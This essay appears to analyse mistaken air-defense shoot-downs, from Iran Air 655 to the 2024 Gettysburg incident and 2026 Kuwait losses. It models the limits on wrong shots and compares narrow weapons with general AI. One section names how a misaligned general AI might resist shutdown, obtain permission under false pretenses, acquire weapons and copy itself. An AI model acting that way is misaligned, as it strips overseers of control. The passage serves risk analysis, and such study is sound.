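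The radio call announcing the first engagement gave the carrier a chance, in principle, to stop it, but the launch came within the same minute, so anyone who objected would have had to recognize the track at once. There was a better chance to stop the second shot, and investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in before it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

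Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the crew of the second jet broadcast a mayday. TWZ reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire. Word spread on the carrier that the cruiser might be firing at friendly aircraft, but the watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

Supervision from outside the ship took five minutes to work. In that time, a cruiser firing one missile every 40 seconds could launch eight, but Gettysburg launched only two. The strike group's command therefore did not keep the number small. The reason must be something aboard the cruiser or a shortage of further targets.

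These officers were supervising a captain instead of a computer, but Hawley's criticism of Patriot crews applies equally to them.

### The second missile and the third jet

The second jet's crew saw the first explosion and then another missile leaving the cruiser. The pilot switched on the afterburners and maneuvered while the missile corrected its course to follow. The two aviators were ready to eject but waited a moment and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, shaking the jet, and exploded in the water.

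Accounts differ on why the missile missed. AP writes that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times says it "deactivated". Two days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the guidance. Shukla credits the pilot's maneuvers.

These explanations are compatible. If someone on the cruiser cut the SM-2's guiding radar beam in the last seconds, the missile would have continued on nearly the same path and could still have passed very close. To the aviators, that might have looked much like a missile that had run out of speed. If AP is right, this is the clearest case among these incidents of a crew recognizing its own mistake while the missile was in flight. But AP's account is a single sentence, and the aviators couldn't see what the ship's crew was doing.

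There is less evidence about the third aircraft. The Navy's report establishes that the crew targeted it and did not fire, but no published account explains why. Someone on the ship may have understood the radio calls or recognized the symbol as friendly. The captain may have wanted to see what happened to the second target first. The aircraft may also have turned away or dropped off the radar, in which case the crew could have held fire without having any doubts about the target.

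The physical limits are easier to rule out. The cruiser was surely not out of missiles, and the crew would hardly have targeted an aircraft that was well out of reach. The narrow function did not help either, just as it had not helped with Patriot in 2003. The first two launches each followed a decision by the captain, who did not make a third. This supports a weak form of the restricted-authority explanation, in which each new launch needed a new human decision and confusion or hesitation was enough to prevent one. It does not show that anyone had discovered the error.

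Even if the crew did refuse the third shot, one refusal is thin evidence about how reliable crews are. In the earlier model, where a crew approves each false target with probability a, the chance of two launches followed by a refusal is

a × a × (1 − a).

A crew that approves half of all false targets would produce this sequence about 13 percent of the time, and one that approves 90 percent would produce it about 8 percent of the time. These figures are too close to distinguish a fairly careful crew from a poor one. A crew that approves 99 percent would produce it only 1 percent of the time, so the third jet is evidence against the idea that this crew would have kept firing almost indefinitely. The model treats each decision as independent, but the explosion of the first jet had probably changed people's thinking by the third.

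After the incident, the Navy restricted the strike group's air defense procedures, sharply reduced its flying for a time and began 15 training initiatives. The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. The Navy has not disclosed what discipline anyone received.

### Three other mistakes in 2024

A German warship had made a similar error in the same waters in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. A person had the chance to stop the engagement but did not. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

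Two deadlier cases are harder to use as evidence. Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot on 26 August 2024 while the jet was helping defend against a large Russian missile and drone attack. A Ukrainian lawmaker blamed a Patriot battery, but Ukraine has not publicly confirmed this. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 crashed in Kazakhstan after being damaged over southern Russia, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defense missiles had exploded near the airliner.

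The public record does not establish what the weapon did automatically or who decided to fire in either case. Any count of the harm done by air defenses should include the airliner, but neither loss can help explain what limited that harm.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command called the losses apparent friendly fire and at first blamed Kuwaiti air defenses. Many people took this to mean a missile battery on the ground, perhaps a Patriot, which Kuwait has. Commentators soon drew lessons about AI from the case.

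The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles (TWZ, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one killed six Americans at a base. Central Command's first statement may still have been correct, because a fighter hunting drones over its own country is part of that country's air defenses, though it is a very different weapon from a Patriot battery.

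The physical evidence supports the newspaper's account. One video shows an F-15E spinning to the ground with its tail fins gone and its engines burning, damage that looks more like that from a small air-to-air missile than a large ground-launched one. Another seems to show the Kuwaiti jet and an F-15E close together in the same frame, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). Nobody has formally authenticated the videos. Every crew member survived, which also fits smaller warheads.

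Central Command does not appear to have published a final finding. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still relied on unnamed sources in describing the losses as Kuwaiti friendly fire. (The pilot in the headline ejected over Kuwait about a month before a surface-to-air missile hit a jet the same pilot was flying over Iran.) The single-pilot account is therefore the best available, but it is not an official conclusion.

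The missile was probably a heat-seeking Sidewinder. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that to fire one, the pilot selects the missile and a radar search mode using switches on the stick and throttle. The radar then locks onto a target almost at once, and the computer points the missile's seeker at it. When the target is in range, the display shows "SHOOT", and the missile launches when the pilot pulls the trigger.

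So much of this is automated too. But the "SHOOT" cue only means that the missile can reach the target, whoever's aircraft it is. The pilot has to identify the aircraft, with help from controllers on the ground, and at this range could probably have seen the other jet. If the press reports are right, one person made the same lethal mistake three times without an automated air defense battery, and rules for such batteries would not have prevented it.

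The former pilot found this baffling and could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. A ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, though the former pilot thought even that barely plausible. Another fighter pilot raised the possibility of a deliberate attack, for which there is no public evidence. Iranian aircraft were in the area that week, and a Qatari fighter shot down two of them. Pilots have also misidentified aircraft at close range before. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s looked at two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq and still shot them down, killing 26 people.

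Three errors in a row are easier to explain if they had the same cause. Suppose a pilot mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy once in 100 encounters. If each judgment were independent, the chance of three consecutive mistakes would be one in a million. But a pilot who had decided, or heard from a controller, that several Iranian fighters were overhead would carry that belief from one target to the next. Requiring a separate decision before the second and third shots would then add hardly any protection.

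This is a problem for Scharre's argument, which depends on people learning of a mistake before the next shot. Gettysburg's crew received radio calls but still fired a second time. The Kuwaiti pilot may never have learned of the mistake, since a burning F-15E would look like a success to someone who thought it was Iranian. It is unknown why the pilot stopped at three. The jet may have run out of suitable missiles or targets, or someone may have intervened by radio.

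### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command gave a preliminary explanation of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

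It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before it crashed, and Central Command has not identified the other aircraft or its weapon. A full investigation is under way. As in the Kuwait incident, the preliminary account points to an aircraft rather than a missile battery or a warship.

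## What limited the harm: removing one limit at a time

Other aircraft seem to have caused the losses over Kuwait and off Oman, so those losses are poor evidence about ships and missile batteries. Five earlier cases allow a direct comparison.

| Case | Who or what decided to fire | Who held the authority | Missiles fired | What ended the firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain of Vincennes | The captain; an admiral agreed | 2 | The missiles destroyed the airliner |
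| Tornado, 2003 | A Patriot lieutenant who trusted the computer's label | The battery, in self-defense | 1 | The missile destroyed the jet |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very probably the computer, after an order to ready the launchers | The Patriot battalion | 2 | The missiles destroyed the jet and the false track disappeared |
| PS752, 2020 | The Tor-M1's operator | A higher command, according to Iran | 2 | The radar lost the airliner; nobody has explained why there was no third launch |
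| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | The captain, unless the admiral objected | 2 | The captain did not fire at a third aircraft, for unknown reasons |

None of these weapons ran out of missiles, and nobody outside the ship or battery stopped an engagement in time. In the first three cases, the firing ended because the missiles had destroyed the only target. There is only weak evidence that Gettysburg's crew stopped itself.

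So the losses stayed low partly because there were few false targets to shoot at. None of the three explanations covers this directly. A battery that mistakes one aircraft for a missile and then detects no other apparent threat will fire once, however many missiles it has and however careless its crew is.

### A ceiling on wrong shots

A simple model separates the limits. For one battery, let M be the number of missiles ready to fire, r the number of aircraft it misclassifies per hour, q the chance that it is allowed to fire at each one, and T the hours until someone stops it. If it uses one missile per aircraft, its average number of wrong shots is at most

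the smaller of M and r × q × T.

This is an upper limit because false targets may come in clusters. On some nights there may be more false targets than missiles, so some would not be fired at, and quieter nights would not make up the difference.

Scharre's damage potential measures how much damage a weapon could do once it is attacking the wrong targets. This model adds how often the weapon mistakes an aircraft for a threat and how often that leads to a launch. Expected deaths equal the expected number of wrong shots per battery multiplied by B (the number of batteries that share the fault), p (the chance that a shot destroys the aircraft), and n (the number of people aboard).

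Crews and commanders mainly control q and T. Missile stocks set M, and range affects r, because a battery can only misclassify aircraft that it can detect. A narrow function has no symbol of its own, and its effect is harder to isolate.

### A misaligned battery near an airport

This example uses a vehicle like the one at Bidkaneh, with a radar picture turned the wrong way. Some of the inputs come from the Tehran shoot-down of 8 January 2020, and the rest are assumptions.

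| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| M | 8 missiles | The Tor-M1's usual load |
| Departures | 3 per hour | Four in the 78 minutes before PS752 |
| Share misclassified | Half, so r = 1.5 | Assumed |
| q | 0.1 | Assumed |
| T | 2 hours | Assumed |
| B | 1 | The misalignment affects one vehicle |
| p | 0.8 | Roughly the record in the five cases |
| n | 150 people | Assumed |

The departures come from the Government of Canada's timeline. The value of p is based on the five cases, in which the weapons fired at six aircraft and destroyed five. That value is probably too high, since mistaken shots that miss attract less attention. Even when an aircraft is destroyed, some of the missiles fired at it may have no effect. Iran's investigators thought this was probably true of the second missile fired at PS752, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target,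 Iran Final Report Claims*.

With every limit in place, the maximum is 1.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 wrong shots, or 36 expected deaths. The next table shows the effect of removing the limits.

| What changes | Wrong shots, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 36 |
| Missiles are unlimited | 0.3 | 36 |
| The battery can reach all the airport's traffic (r = 2.5) | 0.5 | 60 |
| The weapon fires without a human decision (q = 1) | 3 | 360 |
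| Nobody stops it for a day (T = 24) | 3.6 | 432 |
| No human decision, and nobody stops it for a day | 8 | 960 |
| The same, with unlimited missiles | 36 | 4,320 |
| All 29 of Iran's vehicles share the fault, other limits in place | 8.7 | 1,044 |

Removing only the missile limit makes no difference, because a battery that averages 0.3 wrong shots will hardly ever empty its launchers. The missile supply matters only when both human limits are also removed. It then cuts the number of wrong shots from 36 to 8, which would be enough for only four aircraft if the battery fired two missiles at each, as the Iranian operator did. Physical limits are therefore a backstop in this example, and none of the five real cases came near them.

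The tenfold increase from removing the human decision follows from the assumption that the crew approves 10 percent of false targets (q = 0.1). If the crew approved 90 percent, the ceiling with a crew would be 2.7 wrong shots and 324 deaths, and removing the crew would barely raise it. Hawley's criticism of Patriot crews implies that q was closer to 0.9 than to 0.1.

The last row is the least realistic, for two reasons. A misalignment affects one vehicle, so a shared fault would have to be in something like the software. Also, 29 vehicles would not all be next to busy airports.

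The model also omits the airport's response. With no human decision, the battery would attack an aircraft every 40 minutes on average. If the airport stopped all traffic within 10 minutes of the first hit, the chance of a second loss would be about 22 percent (1 − e^(−0.25)). Controllers could stop traffic without knowing who had fired or why, and without any control over the battery.

### If a machine had decided over Tehran

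Suppose the Tor-M1 had fired automatically at anything that seemed to be coming from Iraq towards Tehran. The result depends on when its radar was on. If it was on from 4:54, the first likely victims would have been the two flights to Istanbul, which left at 5:07 and 5:17.

PS752 was hit about three minutes after takeoff and crashed three and a half minutes later. With the same timing, the weapon would have hit the first Istanbul flight at about 5:10, and controllers would have had seven minutes to keep the second on the ground. Losing two aircraft seems quite possible, but losing more seems unlikely, because the next departure was not until 5:39 and PS752 would probably never have left.

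If the radar was on only from 6:07, as Iran maintains, PS752 would still have been the first loss. The next aircraft at risk would have been the Iranian airliner whose pilot saw the missiles and landed at 6:31. It was coming from Shiraz, in the south, and may never have been within range.

Without human decisions, a bad firing rule might well have led to a second loss, and perhaps a third. The misalignment did not affect the airliner's speed or height on the display, and the operator fired despite having that information. A rule that required the speed and low altitude of a cruise missile would have spared every one of these flights.

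### If Aegis had decided over the Gulf

The shoot-down of Iran Air 655 is the strongest evidence for trusting the automated system more. In his report for the U.S. Department of Defense, Fogarty suggested that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

That remark is about a captain reading good data, whereas an automatic weapon would have needed a rule. The released report gives one actual Aegis setting, which labeled very fast tracks as enemies. The other rules below are hypothetical and use conditions from the report.

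| Rule for firing | What Aegis or the ship recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 1,150 to 2,200 knots | About 380 knots | Holds fire |
| Speed of an Iranian F-14 on patrol, 350 to 400 knots | About 380 knots | Fires |
| Replies with the F-14s' military code | Aegis never linked that code to the track | Holds fire |
| Emits fighter radar | None detected | Holds fire |
| Approaching, silent, and within 20 miles | All three | Fires |
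| Approaching, silent, within 20 miles, and descending | Climbing throughout | Holds fire |
| Approaching, silent, within 20 miles, and below 25,000 feet | 13,500 feet at most | Fires |

The rule based on the F-14's speed is bad because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots. Rules requiring a military code or fighter radar would have protected the airliner, but an attacker could defeat them by switching off its transponder or radar. Iranian F-4s had sent no IFF replies when they threatened American ships that April.

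The fifth rule is closest to what the Navy was doing and to the plan Less approved. In April the cruiser USS Wainwright had fired on an Iranian jet that ignored repeated warnings and kept coming. A machine following this rule would have fired on the airliner at 20 miles, nearly two minutes before Rogers turned the key, because it would not have waited for confirmation as he did.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the designers would have required a descent. Crowe's endorsement suggests they might not have. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still come down and attack, and he doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the matter. Fogarty wanted to tell Iran that the Navy would presume aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. Flight 655, on a short trip with an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet, would not have qualified.

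Automation would have removed the errors people made that morning, but a machine built to follow the Navy's thinking at the time would probably have shot down the airliner too, even with accurate data. The case is better evidence for giving captains a clear altitude display than for letting Aegis fire by itself.

Gettysburg's computer showed the returning jets as "unknown", not as missiles. An automatic mode that fired only at tracks labeled as missiles would not have fired at them. A mode that fired at every unknown aircraft approaching the ship would probably have attacked the third jet as well, because the faulty IFF could not have blocked the launch.

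### If Patriot units had kept their authority

After the loss of the F/A-18 in April 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire. What would the units have done if they had kept it?

The crudest estimate assumes that Patriot would have kept destroying friendly aircraft at the same rate. It destroyed two in the first 14 days of major combat. At that rate, it would have destroyed about 2.3 more in the remaining 16 days, with a 10 percent chance of destroying none. Two events are a very weak basis for a rate, and the estimate also assumes that crews learned nothing from the first two losses.

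There is direct evidence that some crews did learn. The battery that held fire on 15 supposed missiles the day after the F/A-18's loss still had the authority to shoot. If the soldiers who described this to Riggs were right, the crew's own judgment prevented what would have been the most dangerous known launch of that period before the Air Force's rule could have done so.

If this battery had been in automatic mode with its launchers ready and had fired two missiles at each track, it would have used 30 of the 32 missiles that a full battery carried under the older loading. If every track was a friendly aircraft and 80 percent of the engagements succeeded, it would have destroyed 12 aircraft. This is an extreme case, since some tracks may have had no aircraft behind them and others might have vanished before launch. Even so, one battery could have done several times the damage that 60 batteries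 did in the whole invasion.

If the Air Force had left authority with wary crews in semi-automatic mode, there might have been no further losses, or one or two, but there could have been many if the crews had kept using automatic mode as before. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be harder on Patriot, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. A crew facing real missiles has less reason to distrust its screen, so the lesson of April 2003 would not protect friendly aircraft as well.

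### The same job with nuclear interceptors

One way to test whether a narrow function limits harm is to keep the function fixed and increase the damage a mistake could do. Safeguard, the source of Patriot's automatic mode, comes close to this test. Its radars found incoming objects, its computers chose targets and its interceptors flew out to destroy them, much as Patriot's do against ballistic missiles.

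Safeguard's interceptors had nuclear warheads. The larger type, Spartan, carried a warhead of about five megatons, designed to explode above the atmosphere. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 km away, and damaged several satellites.

A Spartan launched at a false track could have disrupted electricity and communications over a large area, even if the explosion killed nobody directly. Soviet officers would also have had to work out why a nuclear weapon had gone off above North America. A PAC-3 launched at a false track usually hits nothing, though the launch near Karbala killed one pilot.

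Nike Hercules, an older weapon, is an even closer match for Patriot's work against aircraft. Hawley worked with it as an air defense officer in the early 1970s. The U.S. Army had placed these missiles, many with nuclear warheads, around American cities to destroy formations of Soviet bombers. Their main purpose was to shoot down aircraft, although crews could also fire them at ground targets. One mistaken shot at an airliner could have caused a nuclear explosion in the air near an American city.

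In the model, such a warhead greatly increases the harm per shot and leaves M, r, q and T unchanged. A narrow function therefore sets no upper limit on the harm one mistake can do, which depends on what the weapon fires and what is nearby.

Neither weapon ever made such a mistake, so their records do not show what would have followed. Safeguard operated for only months, and commanders let its computers take over only after someone gave permission to start. But that permission covered the whole battle, so once the crew had it, q was close to 1 for every later target. The site in North Dakota had about 100 interceptors. A single permission for the whole battle makes sense against a massed attack but would give very little protection if the first warning was false.

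### What a narrow function does prevent

The Patriot battery near Karbala had the same goal and the same powers after its error as before. It could not order more missiles, start defending a different army, install its software in a neighboring battery or persuade the tactical director not to switch it off.

Much of the concern about general AI is that a capable system that went wrong might try to increase M by acquiring weapons, q by getting permission under false pretenses, T by resisting shutdown and B by copying itself. A narrow weapon leaves all four where people set them, which helps preserve the limit that Williams and Yampolskiy saw in the AI of 2021.

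This advantage is probably the best reason to treat narrow systems differently. It makes the other limits dependable, but people still decide how strict those limits are. They can give a weapon a hundred nuclear interceptors, permission to fire at will and no human supervision without making it any less narrow.

The five cases also do little to confirm the advantage. None of these weapons could have acquired missiles or resisted shutdown, so it was already certain that they wouldn't. Testing whether narrowness prevents such behavior would require comparing them with general systems in similar jobs, which the shoot-downs don't allow.

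An error can also spread from a narrow weapon without any intention, as false reports did near Karbala and aboard Vincennes. People trusted what the machines displayed, so the machines did not need to be able to persuade them.

### A shoot-down that starts a war

The harm from a shoot-down can also come from how governments respond to it. The Government of Canada lists three occasions in the months before PS752 when Iran and the United States came to the brink of open hostilities. On one of them, in June 2019, Iran shot down an uncrewed American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Nobody died, but President Trump said afterwards that he had called off a retaliatory strike minutes before it was due.

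That shoot-down was deliberate, but a government deciding how to respond may not know whether a shoot-down was deliberate or a mistake, or may not believe the other side's explanation. For three days Iran denied shooting down PS752, and many of the victims' families still do not accept that it was an accident. If Iran had mistakenly shot down an American airliner on the same morning as PS752, it would have done so hours after its missile attack on American troops.

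Suppose that a shoot-down kills D people and has a chance w of starting a war that kills K. The expected deaths from war exceed the direct deaths when

w > D / K.

The shoot-down of Iran Air 655 killed 290 people, so D was 290. Assuming a war between Iran and the United States would have killed 100,000 people, the expected deaths from war would have exceeded the deaths on the airliner if the chance of war was more than about 1 in 345.

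No war followed in any of the five cases, but this is weak evidence that the risk of war was low. In three cases, the victims were on the same side as the weapon's operators. In the fourth, Iran shot down an airliner carrying mostly people bound for Canada, a country it was not fighting, and the dispute went to court. Only the attack on Iran Air 655 killed an adversary's citizens during a confrontation. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, for reasons that included its recent defeats on the ground. One peaceful outcome is not enough to establish that the risk of war was below 1 in 345.

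A narrow function does not reduce this danger, because the weapon has nothing more to do once it has hit the aircraft. Limited range and missile stocks do not help either, since one missile may be enough. The only restrictions that help are those that prevent the first shot, and in all five cases the existing ones failed to do so. After the shot, the danger depends on how quickly and honestly the responsible government explains what happened.

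### Refusals that nobody recorded

The opening table includes only cases in which a weapon fired. A defender of human control can fairly object that it leaves out every false target that crews declined to fire on, and that there may have been thousands of these.

The rate at which Patriot crews approved shots at false targets in 2003 depends heavily on which refusals are counted and how. One crew approved a shot at a false target, the Tornado. The F/A-18 does not count here if the computer launched by itself. Officers refused to fire on at least two occasions, once when another battery spared the F/A-18's companion and once when the 15 supposed missiles appeared. If each occasion counts once, crews approved one false target in three. If each of the 15 tracks counts separately, they approved one in 17, or 6 percent. If they also knowingly rejected 200 of the other false tracks, the figure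 falls below half a percent.

Fogarty reports that U.S. Navy ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before Vincennes fired. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The released text mentions no missile fired at any of these aircraft. If none was fired and the challenges were independent, the record would suggest that the chance of a challenge leading to a missile launch was below 2 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

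But the challenges that ended peacefully don't necessarily show crews choosing not to fire, because many of the aircraft may have answered or turned away, leaving the crew nothing to decide. Turning away could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight turned on an American frigate's instructions and immediately had a near miss with another airliner. The incident is on record because air traffic controllers in Dubai protested.

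Many unrecorded refusals would strengthen the restricted-authority explanation, because they would mean that crews kept q low. They would not change how the firing ended in the five cases, where nobody refused the first shot.

Missing records can also make crews look better than they were. A wrong shot that misses may never become public, and a crew that holds fire on a hostile aircraft may look prudent until the aircraft attacks, as an Iraqi warplane did to USS Stark in 1987. A fair measure must count both the shots crews took and the shots they withheld, against real threats and against friendly or civilian aircraft.

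To get it, a military would have to log every track that the software or the crew marked as hostile, even when nobody fired. For each one, the log would need:

- the radar and IFF data, with the time of every change to the label
- the weapon's mode, and who held engagement authority
- who approved or refused the shot, how long they took and what new information they had
- what the object turned out to be, according to a source outside the battery, such as civilian radar or the aircraft's own recorder

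The military would also have to count the friendly aircraft that flew within range without raising any alarm. Without that count, r is unknown.

Some of these records already exist. The tapes from Vincennes captured many operators' actions, but analysts could not recover the console actions of the three people whose checks mattered most: the captain, the air-battle adviser and the tactical action officer. Iran's coordination center seems to record its messages too, because Iranian investigators reported that the missile operator's last message was missing from the recordings. If so, the recordings, which Iran has not released, should also show whether the crew asked about the four earlier departures and was told to leave them alone.

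Even with a complete log, crews would have to refuse about 300 false targets in a row before an analyst could be 95 percent confident that they approve fewer than 1 in 100. Exercises could supply that many cases faster than wars. In 1988 Fogarty suggested that some of the target drones in live-missile exercises should fly like airliners and send the matching IFF codes. Crews in an exercise expect tricks and know that no passengers are at risk, so they would probably do better than crews in combat, and a poor result would be strong evidence that crews would also do poorly in combat.
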